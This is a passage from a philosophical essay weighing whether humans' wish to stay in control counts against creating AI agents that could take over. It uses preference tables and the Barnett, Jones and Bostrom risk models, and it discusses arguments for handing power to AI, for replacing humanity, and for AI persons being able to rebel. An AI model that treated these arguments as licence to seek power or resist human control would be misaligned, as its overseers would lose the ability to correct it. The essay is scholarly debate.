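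Humans are neither clearly a dominant group nor clearly a subordinate one, because they dominate the planet now but would be subordinate after a takeover. Basque separatists want Basques to govern the Basque Country, but few people would compare them with segregationists, because the separatists are trying to avoid being ruled by others. A ruling caste that wants to keep every office for itself is trying to keep ruling others. While no AI agents exist, humans who want to stay in charge resemble the separatists, at least in their relation to AI. If they created AI agents and permanently kept them from power, they would resemble the ruling caste.

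AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary that attacks utilitarian influence in AI companies, offers another justification for partiality. It recommends Eigenism, a theory on which a person should care more about those who are more closely connected to her. Eigenism explains why parents may favour their children, and it would let people show AI systems some consideration without letting those systems replace humanity. But it doesn't clearly separate loyalty to humans from loyalty to a race. A white segregationist's friends and relatives are probably mostly white, so the theory could support his favouring white people. It could also support a lonely man's favouring his AI companion over a human stranger, since he may be closer to the companion.

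A defence of favouring humans over animals does not automatically extend to AI. *Slandering Speciesism* objects to philosophers' contempt for the idea of human kinship. But it accepts that if some members of another species could contract with humans and make claims on them, humans would have to recognise every member of that species as a moral equal. No other animal on Earth can do this, but the laboratory's agents could from the day they were switched on. Williams thought that people who met intelligent aliens and asked only how humans should treat them would be seriously underestimating the problem.

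### Beings who are never created

Another reply to the comparison with racism is that racism has living victims. A citizen barred from office for being black loses something important and can complain about it, whereas an AI agent that is never created loses nothing. If the fact that a life would be good is no reason to create it, as the procreation asymmetry holds, then nobody owes the agent an existence.

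Three cases test whether the lack of a victim is what makes a preference acceptable.

- A couple want a baby and not a robot.
- A town wants to keep out people who already exist and would like to move in.
- A majority wants no more children born to a minority.

The example of the couple comes from the same commenter who denied that any preferences are fundamentally immoral. Neither the baby nor the robot suffers if the couple don't create it, and their preference doesn't seem to insult robots, so it is hard to see why anyone would ignore that preference.

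The town's wish to keep newcomers out does harm them, but whether it counts morally depends on the residents' reasons. If the wells can't supply any more houses, the wish has some weight, though it may not be enough if the newcomers are fleeing a war. If the residents want to keep people out because of their race, the wish seems to have no weight at all. The newcomers lose the same house in both cases, so that loss can't explain why the wish seems to count in only one of them.

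In the remaining case, the children never exist, so they aren't victims, but the majority's wish seems as bad as the segregationist's. Part of the explanation may be that members of the minority want children and the majority would have to stop them. To remove that factor, suppose the minority has decided for religious reasons to have no more children. The majority is delighted, because it thinks the world will be better without such people. The government then considers building a nursery in the minority's district, which might change some couples' minds. The majority's wish still seems to give the government no reason against building it.

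| Preference | Keeps out someone who exists? | Rests on contempt for a group? | Seems to count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple want a baby, not a robot | No | No | Yes |
| A town turns newcomers away to save water | Yes | No | Yes, but their need may outweigh it |
| A town turns newcomers away because of their race | Yes | Yes | No |
| A majority wants no more children born to a minority | No | Yes | No |

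Whether a preference seems to count depends on whether it rests on contempt, not on whether it excludes anyone. The reply that uncreated AI agents have no complaint is therefore incomplete, because even if not creating them wrongs none of them, people's wish not to create them could still be objectionable in the same way as the majority's preference.

One explanation of why the majority's wish is wrong is that it insults living people. A majority that thinks it would be better if no more members of the minority were born can hardly regard the living members as equals. The insult doesn't depend on their finding out. Keeping the wish secret would spare their feelings but wouldn't make it any more acceptable.

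Suppose that the group also has no living members. The last of them died a century ago, but a clinic still has some of their frozen embryos. A childless couple ask for one, and the majority objects because it despises the vanished group. No one in the group is left to insult, but many people would still give the objection no weight. Their reason may be that it insults the dead, or that the contempt rests on false beliefs. Intuitions about such a strange case are also less reliable. Still, the case suggests that contempt can disqualify a preference even when its target doesn't exist.

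For AI, the insult to living beings is harder to find, because nobody knows whether any existing AI system can mind anything or has moral standing. If none can or does, a wish that their successors never rule insults nobody. If some do have moral standing, the claim that AI systems are unfit to govern because of what they are made of would apply to them too, and they would be in a position somewhat like the living minority's.

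The control preference also needn't involve a low opinion of AI. The majority wants the minority to have no more children because it thinks badly of them. But Ruth can believe that the laboratory's agents would be wiser and kinder than any human politician and still want humans to govern. If her preference doesn't depend on contempt for AI, Dworkin's suspicion of the white student's wish doesn't apply to it.

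One way to find out is to ask Ruth about other possible rulers. If she would object just as strongly to wise and kind aliens made of flesh and blood, then she objects to being governed by outsiders, as the Basque separatists do. But if she would accept those aliens and refuse equally good rulers made of silicon, her preference is much more like the segregationist's. It might also help to ask her what AI systems should be allowed to do short of ruling. Someone who would let them vote and stand for office, as long as they couldn't take over, has a different preference from someone who thinks a machine should never have any rights.

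The laboratory's opponents probably include both kinds of people. If 20 of every 70 opposed the agents only out of contempt, the argument would have to rely on the preferences of the other 50.

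## The preferences of the AI agents that would be created

Even if the preferences of those 50 people count, the laboratory can answer that its agents will have preferences too. They will presumably want to go on existing and may want to govern, and they could soon outnumber humans. A preference utilitarian might think the agents' preferences cancel the human ones, but the agents don't exist yet, and philosophers disagree about whether the preferences a being would have are any reason to create it.

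### Reasons to create a life

Suppose a couple learn that any child they conceive this year would live in constant pain and die young. They have a strong reason to wait. Another couple know that their child would be happy, but they don't want children. Hardly anyone thinks they owe it to the child to conceive. The procreation asymmetry is the view, generalised from such cases, that we have a reason not to create a life that would be bad, but no reason to create a life just because it would be good.

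If the asymmetry is correct, the laboratory has a reason not to create agents that would be miserable, but the fact that agents would be happy gives it no reason to create them.

Both halves of the asymmetry are hard to defend at once. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* explains the difficulty using moral actualism, the view that only people who have existed, do exist or will exist give us moral reasons. On this view, a happy child who is never conceived gives no one a reason to conceive it, because that child is merely possible. But if everyone whose existence depends on our choices is merely possible, the suffering child gives the first couple no reason to wait either.

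One solution is to treat these reasons as conditional. Frick defends the asymmetry in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, and on his kind of account we have reason to ensure that if someone exists, her life goes well. Similarly, the reason to keep promises doesn't give anyone a reason to make more of them. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that this solution assumes what it needs to prove. If we can have a reason, for a person's own sake, to avoid a world in which she exists and is miserable, it is unclear why we can't also have a reason, for her sake, to bring about one in which she exists and is happy.

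The intuition behind the asymmetry may also be weaker than it looks. *The sequence argument against the procreation asymmetry* (2024) notes that most people deny we are obliged to create happy people, but may still think there is some reason to. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) accepts such a reason but considers it weaker than the reason not to create someone whose life would be bad to the same degree. Other philosophers still defend the full asymmetry, including Roberts (2025), who argues in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that two of McMahan's arguments against it fall short.

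If McMahan is right, the agents' good lives would be some reason to create them, which would have to be weighed against the human preference. The argument against creating them would still succeed without the asymmetry, because it claims only that the human preference is a pro tanto reason. The asymmetry matters for the stronger claim that nothing about the agents themselves counts in favour of creating them.

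### The exchange under Barnett's post

The commenter who compared having a baby with getting a robot made this stronger claim in reply to Barnett's charge of speciesism. The commenter argued that existing humans overwhelmingly want humanity to continue, and that we needn't weigh this preference against those of possible AI systems, which have no preferences now and never will unless somebody creates them. On this view, leaving them uncreated isn't bad for them, but humanity's end would be bad for the people who don't want it.

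A critic in the thread replied that the asymmetry doesn't make present preferences the only ones that matter. Otherwise it would be fine to cause unlimited suffering as long as the victims hadn't been born yet. The commenter answered that those victims would exist and suffer, whereas someone who never exists suffers nothing. The commenter didn't dispute the critic's further point that even someone who accepts the asymmetry should care whether human or AI rule would be better for whoever does exist.

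They did disagree about choices between two populated futures. The critic argued that if one future will contain people and the other AI systems, the future with fewer unfulfilled preferences is better on a sensible person-affecting view. Anyone who opposes replacement on person-affecting grounds therefore has to compare the two futures rather than just point out that people alive today are against it. The commenter replied that if we can choose which successors to create, we can also choose to create none, which would be advisable if humans and AI systems would both have bad lives.

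The commenter is right that this is an option, but we still need a comparison. A family choosing between two flats can also stay where they are, but if they are going to move, they still need to know which flat is damp. The laboratory also can't choose a future without successors, because people will go on having children whether or not it switches on its agents.

However, the critic's view needs more than the person-affecting idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Different couples would meet under different governments, so after a few generations the two futures would contain different people. If everyone in both futures has a life worth living, nobody in the worse future would have been better off in the other one, where they wouldn't exist. To prefer the future with fewer unfulfilled preferences, the critic has to count unfulfilled preferences as bad regardless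 of whether their holders could have been better off.

### Three ways of counting

A small example shows how much depends on whose preferences we count. Suppose ten people are alive now. Under human rule, twenty more humans will live after them. Under AI rule, twenty more humans and twenty AI agents will. In a third future, no humans or AI agents will come after them. Every human and AI agent has ten equally strong preferences.

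| | Human-run future | AI-run future | No successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten present people | 80 satisfied, 20 frustrated | 75 satisfied, 25 frustrated | 50 satisfied, 50 frustrated |
| Twenty later humans | 140 satisfied, 60 frustrated | 180 satisfied, 20 frustrated | – |
| Twenty AI agents | – | 190 satisfied, 10 frustrated | – |

Seven of the ten present people want humans in charge, so AI rule frustrates seven preferences that human rule would satisfy. Better medicine under AI rule satisfies two preferences that would otherwise go unfulfilled, so the net loss is five. The later humans do better under AI rule because the agents govern well and few people who grow up under them object. If there are no successors, many present people will not have the children they wanted, or anyone to carry on their work.

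| View | What it adds up | Human-run | AI-run | No successors | Best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Everyone's satisfied preferences minus their frustrated ones | 140 | 390 | 0 | AI-run |
| Present people only | The same, for the ten people alive now | 60 | 50 | 0 | Human-run |
| Frustration whenever it occurs | Everyone's frustrated preferences (fewer is better) | 80 | 55 | 50 | No successors |

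The total view here measures well-being by satisfied preferences, and it favours AI rule partly because the agents add 180 to the sum. Without them, AI rule would still lead by 210 to 140, because later humans do better under it. So a defender of human rule can't reverse the total view's ranking just by refusing to count the agents.

If only present people count, human rule comes out slightly ahead. AI rule would come out ahead if medicine satisfied eight more of their preferences instead of two. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, now bases his case for speeding up AI largely on such benefits to people alive today.

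On the view that counts frustrated preferences whenever they occur, AI rule is better than human rule, as the critic thought it might be. But that result depends on how many agents there are, even if each is nearly content. With eighty agents instead of twenty, and one in twenty of their preferences still frustrated, AI rule would involve 85 frustrated preferences and human rule 80, so human rule would be better. On the total view, the additional agents would strengthen the case for AI rule, raising its score from 390 to 930.

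This view also ranks a future without successors first, because people who never exist have no frustrated preferences. That is hard to accept when everyone created in the example would have most of their preferences satisfied. A supporter of the asymmetry could avoid this result by judging whole lives, so that creating someone whose life is good overall counts neither for nor against a future. The later humans and the agents would then make no difference, so the preferences of the ten present people would settle the matter in favour of human rule, as the commenter wanted. But it would also make no difference whether later humans had three frustrated preferences each or only one, which seems just as hard to accept.

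### Once the agents exist

If the laboratory switches on the agents and they want a share of power, the asymmetry no longer justifies ignoring their preferences, because the agents now exist and those preferences can be frustrated. The seven in ten may have had a good reason to oppose creating the agents, but anyone who accepted that reason because they think unjustified preferences count must now count the agents' preferences too.

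A further question is whether the agents would have preferences that matter morally. Barnett pointed out in *A reflection on the posts I have written* that preference utilitarianism could give their preferences moral worth. So could functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by the role they play, whatever the mind is made of. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, an online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, a book opposing the race to superintelligence, expresses care for minds of every kind but doubts that the superintelligent systems now in prospect would be conscious in the ways that count. Soares, who co-wrote the book, imagines an AI system that fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows nobody watches. A hedonist would see no value in this, while a preference utilitarian would have to decide whether it matters that a system that feels nothing gets what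 it wants.

If the agents' preferences do matter, the laboratory can change the balance of preferences by making copies. Suppose that 70 of a town's 100 residents oppose AI rule and 30 support it. The laboratory then runs 200 copies of an agent that wants AI systems to govern. If all these preferences are equally strong, the balance now favors AI rule by 230 to 70, though no resident has changed their mind. The asymmetry implies that the prospect of 200 satisfied agents was no reason to make the copies. But once the copies exist, denying them AI rule frustrates 200 preferences.

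The residents could fairly complain that the laboratory has packed the electorate, but the copies didn't choose to be made. If the copies' preferences count for less because somebody created them to win an argument, then the preferences of a child whose parents wanted another vote for their party also count for less. It would be better to consider the residents' preference before anyone makes the copies, when respecting it doesn't require frustrating the copies' preferences.

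This gives the laboratory another reason to hold back. If it expects the agents to want power that humans want to keep, creating them ensures that one side or the other will be frustrated. On the view that frustration counts whenever it occurs, this is a reason against creating the agents. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry's claim about bad lives and extends it to preferences can agree. Waiting doesn't require the laboratory to rule out AI successors forever. *If Anyone Builds It* supports backing off now while hoping that humans will eventually share the universe with new kinds of minds.

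The preferences of humans and AI systems need not conflict completely. Barnett, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, expected that AI systems trained on human data would largely share human moral concepts, even if their preferences differed. He was happy to bring them into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as he would with human children. This may be compatible with the control preference, since someone can want humans to keep decisive power and still accept AI systems having some. But if each copy of an AI system had a vote, AI systems could quickly gain decisive control by being copied.

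### Agents that want humans in charge

Another way to avoid the conflict is to build agents that want humans to rule. The seven in ten would keep human government, and the agents would be glad about it. If only preferences count, this looks better than creating agents that want power or creating none, at least if the agents also provide the new medicines.

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that creating AI servants can involve a wrong even if they are content. He considers servants that are about as intelligent as humans and matter morally for their own sake. They enjoy serving humans and could leave at any time, but they have no desires unrelated to their service. Bales argues that creating them impairs their autonomy, their ability to govern themselves.

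Part of Bales's argument concerns what AI servants want. Such a servant wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat. He compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who is utterly devoted to serving her husband, buying the clothes he prefers and inviting the guests he wants. She seems to lack autonomy even though she is willing, and she at least has some desires of her own.

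Bales thinks that shaping a being's desires so that it will be a tool for its maker disrespects its agency. The being may also be unable to give up those desires, because it has no other desires that could lead it to reconsider. Everyone's desires have causes, and Bales doesn't think this alone makes anyone less autonomous.

The asymmetry alone gives no reason against creating these servants, since their lives are happy. Bales argues that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off, in reply to the objection that a servant can't complain about being made this way because otherwise it wouldn't exist. For example, a husband may wrong his wife by changing her restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. Most people would condemn the couple even if the child's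 life were better than no life.

Bales's argument applies less strongly to some agents that want humans in charge. An agent could want humans to settle questions of war and planetary government but also want to write music, make friends and argue about chess openings, so its desires wouldn't all derive from human ones. Bales allows that agents with a wide enough range of independent desires might keep their autonomy while serving humans to some extent. But he would still object if their makers had instilled the desire for human rule to benefit themselves.

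Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, objects to a wider range of designs. He calls an AI system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. He uses "person" to mean a being with moral standing similar to a human's. He argues that no AI person should be safe and aligned, because persons ought to respect themselves enough to reject their makers' values and rebel if badly treated.

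One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Klara, the artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who would gladly die to make a girl's life slightly better. Klara is happy, but he thinks her makers did something terrible by giving her the intelligence to recognise her own worth without the emotional capacity to value herself as an equal. He contrasts her with a man who has cleaned a university cafeteria since the 1980s because he likes the life it gives him. He also serves others, but he would quit if conditions became bad enough.

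Schwitzgebel's argument allows for an agent that accepts being governed by humans, much as the cleaner accepts his job. It might think that humans govern tolerably well and that a struggle for power would be dreadful. But it would have to be able to change its mind, so humans would have no guarantee of staying in charge. An agent with self-respect might want only equal rights, and humans who treated it fairly might never face a rebellion. People who want no AI system to be able to overrule them would probably still object to creating it.

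Schwitzgebel concedes that classical utilitarians will probably disagree with him, since a world full of delighted AI slaves contains a great deal of pleasure. Preference utilitarians are in a similar position, because Klara gets what she wants. If they approve of creating her for that reason, they should also consider a future in which AI rulers raise human children to love AI rule. After a few generations, nobody would still prefer human control. Anyone who objects to that future even though everyone in it is content needs a reason other than unfulfilled preferences, and that reason may also count against building Klara.

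Developers can avoid the problem by not creating AI persons. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to safe and aligned AI systems that lack humanlike moral standing, but he thinks developers shouldn't build systems to be safe and aligned unless they know the systems lack that standing. He allows an exception if creating one safe and aligned AI person were the only way to save humanity. Otherwise, if he and Bales are right, concern for the agents and the human preference both support not creating AI persons, at least until somebody can build ones that respect themselves and don't threaten human control.

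### Shiller's case for replacement

Derek Shiller reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that once we can create artificial beings whose lives are significantly better than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should arrange for humanity to die out and leave the planet's resources to them. His argument doesn't depend on anyone's wish to exist. It depends on a principle about future generations:

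- If we can make later generations much better off, and the cost to us is small by comparison, we should do it, even if different beings will exist as a result.

Shiller defends it by comparing it with the more familiar principle that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when doing so harms future generations far more than it helps us. Most people think it would be wrong to profit from heating the climate even if the victims would never have existed without our decision. If changing who exists doesn't excuse making the future worse, he sees no good reason why it should cancel our reason to make the future better.

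The principle doesn't require rejecting the procreation asymmetry. Someone could deny that happy lives are worth creating for their own sake, but still think that if later beings will exist, it is better for them to have good lives. Shiller leaves open which explanation is right. The critic in the forum exchange similarly compared two populated futures, though in terms of unfulfilled preferences.

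Shiller also assumes that artificial minds could have every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness, and that we could avoid giving them human vices such as cruelty. Humans would then be a poor use of land and energy. He expects it to be easier to build good lives from scratch than to improve our own. He answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that artificial beings could be more diverse still, and that a token human population could survive in small communities.

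The principle applies only if present people would lose comparatively little, and Shiller thinks this is possible. Nobody would have to die early, since each generation could have fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He acknowledges that we would like human beings always to exist, but he doesn't believe that "any weighty justification can be found for this preference". He compares such attachments to biases in favour of one's own sex or race.

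Showing that a preference is unjustified doesn't show that frustrating it does little harm. If frustrating an unjustified preference harms the person who has it, Shiller has to count what people lose when they learn that humanity is going to end, even if they live in comfort until it does. He could reply that the gains would far outweigh this loss, but he would need a separate argument for that. The comparison with racial bias would help him only if the preference rested on contempt, and a wish for grandchildren usually doesn't.

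Shiller claims only that replacement is the good and decent thing for humanity to do, and leaves open whether it is a duty. He says explicitly that he isn't justifying replacement by force against the wishes of people now alive, or claiming that anyone should be barred from having natural children. His argument therefore gives people a reason to give up their preference for a human future, and if they freely gave it up, replacement would no longer frustrate it. It doesn't entitle the laboratory to go ahead while seven in ten people still object.

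## How much weight the preference has against other interests

The control preference of the seven in ten is a reason not to create the AI, but the laboratory's medicines could save people who will otherwise die, which is a reason to create it. If we grant that the preference counts, we still need to know how much. That depends on how strongly people hold it and on how much a decision changes the probability of takeover.

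### The price of a pause

In the comments under his essay on delaying AI, Barnett estimated how a pause would affect people alive today. He assumed that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent, a figure his critic had once used, to 1 per cent. About 63 million people die each year, and the number should reach about 74 million in 2035, so he used an average of 68 million. If AI-enabled medicine would have saved them all, about 680 million people, or 8.3 per cent of the world's population, would die because of the pause. Many of them would be old, but Barnett thought their deaths comparable to deaths in war because the same medicine would probably have given them many more years.

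The critic replied that he had meant 2 per cent as a lower bound, and that he expected a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. He accepted that this was controversial, and that if the reduction is below about one point a year and future lives count for nothing, pausing does more harm than good. The exact break-even point is 0.83 points. Since 68 million is 0.83 per cent of 8.2 billion, a year's pause has to reduce the risk by that much to save as many expected lives as it loses. The critic suspected that other policies could bring many of the benefits of a pause while delaying medical research less.

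Neither of them gave the control preference a number. The following extension of Barnett's sum goes beyond anything they wrote. With 8.2 billion people alive, cutting a risk of universal death by one point saves 82 million expected lives, which is 598 million fewer than the pause costs. Now suppose that a takeover also frustrates everyone's control preference, and that this is as bad for each person as losing *w* further lives. The pause is justified if

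82 million × (1 + *w*) > 680 million,

so *w* has to be greater than about 7.3. The control preference would have to be worth about seven more lives per person. If the pause cut the risk by ten points, it would save 820 million expected lives and come out ahead without any help from the control preference.

This calculation makes several assumptions:

- A takeover kills everyone.
- AI medicine would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, and a pause delays all of it.
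- Every death counts equally, and a pause has no other costs or benefits.
- Everyone has the control preference, and has it equally strongly.
- People who don't exist yet count for nothing.

Changing these assumptions can change the result a lot. If AI medicine would prevent only half of all deaths, the control preference would have to be worth about three lives per person instead of seven. If only seven in ten people have the preference and the rest are indifferent, it would have to be worth more than ten lives to each person who has it.

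Since nobody has seven lives to give up, we can express a preference of that strength as a willingness to take risks. Someone with such a preference would accept an 8.3 per cent chance of dying in the next decade to make takeover one percentage point less likely. A veteran of a war of independence might accept that risk, but Ruth wouldn't, because she would give up only two good years in a hundred for human rule, or 10.5 while she is unsure what AI rulers would be like. Barnett's critic imagined a similar trade-off, between superintelligence in two years with a 2 per cent risk of killing everyone and a twenty-year pause that would reduce the risk to 1 per cent. He could see the selfish case against waiting, but said he valued humanity's survival a fair amount. At Barnett's death rate, he would have to value it at more than fifteen lives per person to prefer the pause.

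In another forum discussion with Barnett, one participant thought that people who care mainly about the far future should wait until another year's delay would reduce the risk by only 0.1 to 0.01 percentage points. He guessed that ordinary people's preferences might imply a threshold about three times as high. On Barnett's figures, a catastrophe would have to be roughly 3 to 28 times as bad as the deaths it causes to justify that threshold. But the participant had low confidence in his guess, which he based partly on the belief that people don't care much about extending life. If that is true, they would lose less from a pause than Barnett assumed, and their wish for humanity to continue needn't be so strong to justify the same threshold.

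The laboratory's takeover is different because it kills nobody. Suppose the takeover is certain if the laboratory switches on its agents, but people could develop the same medicines ten years later with AI systems too limited to take over. Waiting would still lead to 680 million deaths and would save no lives. But because it would prevent a certain takeover, the control preference would have to be worth only about a twelfth of a life per person to justify waiting. If seven in ten people want human rule and the other three want AI rule just as strongly, it would have to be worth about a fifth of a life to each person. People have taken greater risks than that to govern themselves, although they usually expected the alternative to be cruel.

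### What the formal models find

Barnett's sum includes only deaths. AI could also make people much richer, and Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated what one-off risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. He assumed that AI raises growth in consumption from 2 to 10 per cent a year. If every doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount, a risk of about 35 per cent is worth taking. But each doubling may help less than the last. In another version of the model, well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, so well-being is 6 now and can never exceed 7. The largest risk worth taking is then 4.9 per cent, and even infinite consumption would raise this limit only to 7.1 per cent.

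Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change people's chances of being alive. Money can only improve people's lives so much, but that doesn't reduce the value of additional years.

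Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighed the years of life that superintelligence could add against the risk that it would kill everyone. He assumed that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if medicine kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence made such medicine possible but carried a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it would raise life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or for any risk below 97 per cent. If survivors had only 60 years left on average, the limit would be 33 per cent.

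This doesn't mean that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die immediately or live twice as long. His later models account for such caution and for the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In these models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if safety research moves very fast, and if it moves very slowly, waiting hardly justifies the deaths that occur in the meantime. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so many versions of his model favour developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that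 selfish actors should accept even greater ones.

Neither Jones's model nor Bostrom's calculation includes people's preferences about who controls the future. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that this could justify accepting less risk. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic faulted Bostrom's calculation for "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems", and mentioned people's wishes that the world not end and that they live in a world they understand. The reply was that people do have such preferences, but that the calculation is one component of a fuller moral view.

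We can add the control preference to both models in the same way. Let *V* be the value of a successful launch and *B* the value of never launching. Launching with a catastrophe risk of *x* is worthwhile if (1 − *x*)*V* > *B*, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − *B*/*V*. If catastrophe also frustrates a preference worth *k* times *V*, the condition becomes (1 − *x*)*V* − *xkV* > *B*, and the largest acceptable risk is (1 − *B*/*V*)/(1 + *k*). The table shows the results for three values of *k*.

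| Model | Preference ignored (*k* = 0) | As bad again as the lost future (*k* = 1) | Seven times as bad (*k* = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% | 49% | 12% |
| Jones, wealth and longer lives | 29% | 15% | 3.6% |
| Jones, wealth only | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Even with a very strong control preference, Bostrom's limit is 12 per cent, which is higher than Jones's limit for wealth alone with no control preference. AI's effect on people's lifespans can therefore matter more than how strongly they want humans in charge. If AI mostly brings wealth, even a fairly small risk is too high.

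These totals also hide disagreements between people who would gain from an early launch and people who would lose. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worse off usually favours launching earlier. Barnett's critic, in his mid-twenties, thought slowing AI was very much in his own interest. Barnett answered that a typical 25-year-old American man has a 4.3 per cent chance of dying before he is 45, and asked whether the critic had elderly relatives he cared about. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents want their grandchildren to be safe and grandchildren want their grandparents to live.

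But people may not prefer what would benefit them, as Bostrom acknowledges. Walter, who is eighty-five, stands to gain more from the medicines than almost anyone, but he opposes the agents. If we count the years he could gain and ignore his opposition, we count him as a supporter of the laboratory against his will.

### How future populations swamp the living

All of these limits give people in the distant future little or no weight. On the total view, everyone who will ever live counts as much as anyone alive now. This view also favoured AI rule in the small example with thirty humans and twenty agents. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes leaving most high-stakes decisions to thoroughly tested AI systems that think carefully about ethics. The essay cites Bostrom's earlier estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many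 digital minds as humans. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if AI systems are more likely than humans to take those minds' interests seriously, handing over power would, in expectation, benefit at least billions of beings for each human who loses a say.

Even a tiny benefit to each digital mind could outweigh the human preference for control. If AI rule made each mind better off by a trillionth of a life, the total gain would be worth a thousand lives for every human, so a control preference worth seven lives per person would make almost no difference.

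The same arithmetic could favour human rule, since humans might take better care of digital minds. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives considerations on both sides. Some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings, and AI systems that share human preferences might help them. But many people want to leave nature as it is, and AI systems that don't share that preference might cover protected land with data centres that support huge numbers of conscious minds.

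This uncertainty doesn't give present preferences much weight either. Suppose that the difference between the better and worse government for each digital mind is worth one whole life to it. A control preference worth seven lives per person could then settle the matter only if the probability that AI rule is better and the probability that human rule is better differed by less than seven parts in a quadrillion. On the total view, the preferences of people now alive, including their wish to go on living as well as their wish to govern, are therefore almost certain not to matter, whichever government is better.

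Counting later generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones gave the future more weight, the largest acceptable risk in his infinite-growth scenario fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI had no effect on mortality. If AI halved mortality, the limit rose from about 30 to 91 per cent, because later generations would live longer too. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan eventually doubles the number of people alive, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for the longer lives.

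### Diminishing returns and group shares

One way to resist swamping is to deny that a future with twice as much well-being is always twice as good. Suppose each doubling of total well-being adds the same value. A quadrillionfold increase is only about fifty doublings, so if each doubling is worth one life per person now alive, all the digital minds together are worth about fifty lives per person. Making every digital life 1 per cent better would be worth only 1.4 per cent of a life per person, and Ruth's two years in a hundred would outweigh it.

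The diminishing returns have to apply to the total and not just to each life. Hong (2024) points out in *Group prioritarianism* that even if well-being above the best human level counted for nothing, replacing one happy human with ten equally happy AI systems would still increase the total. The drawback of applying diminishing returns to the total is that, if suffering works the same way, the second billion victims of a disaster matter less than the first billion. How much one person's pain matters would then depend on how many others are in pain, including people on other planets she doesn't know about.

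Hong prefers to apply diminishing returns to groups. He imagines AI systems so efficient that the resources needed for one happy human could support ten of them, each with a hundred times as much well-being. Maximising total or average well-being would mean giving these systems all the resources, and so would ordinary prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to worse-off individuals. Hong's alternative gives extra weight to worse-off groups. One of his examples is a choice between a nature reserve that benefits 100 polar bears by five units each and a shopping mall that benefits 1,000 humans by one unit each but wipes out the bears. The mall produces twice as much well-being, yet many people would choose the reserve.

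To divide resources between humans and AI systems, Hong takes the total well-being of each group, applies a function that rises more and more slowly, and adds the results. Suppose the function is a square root, humans get *x* per cent of all resources, and AI systems get *y* per cent. The best division maximises

√*x* + √(1,000*y*), where *x* + *y* = 100.

The division is best when moving a little from one group to the other gains nothing, which happens when *y* = 1,000*x*. Humans then get about 0.1 per cent. Even that share of the Milky Way would include at least a hundred million stars, so under Hong's theory humans can get a great deal even when their share is small. With logarithms instead of square roots, the split is 50/50.

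Hong's formula is about resources, but the logarithmic version can also weigh a loss of control if we count frustrated preferences as a loss of well-being. Suppose that AI rule makes the AI group 10 per cent better off and, because people hate it, makes humans 10 per cent worse off. The human loss would count slightly more, even if there were a quadrillion AI systems for every human. This gives the control preference much more weight than the total view does. However, if humans lost only 1 per cent, AI rule would be better.

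The theory depends on which groups count. If each person is a group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and AI systems are all one group, humans lose their protection. Hong suggests defining groups by features that help explain large differences in well-being, though he doesn't offer a complete theory. He also admits that history would matter, so whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or an equally well-off non-Egyptian could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Hong thinks this is an advantage because it makes sense of reparations for past injustice, but the chocolate bar case remains hard to explain.

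Hong's theory gives only limited support to the argument against creating the agents. Hong holds that we can't rank worlds that contain different groups, because otherwise people could improve the world just by inventing groups. On this view, we have no reason to create a group of highly efficient AI systems, but creating them wouldn't make the world worse. Once they existed, human extinction would make the world worse. But humans could keep their share of resources even while AI systems ruled them, as they do in the laboratory's future.

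### Dividing space

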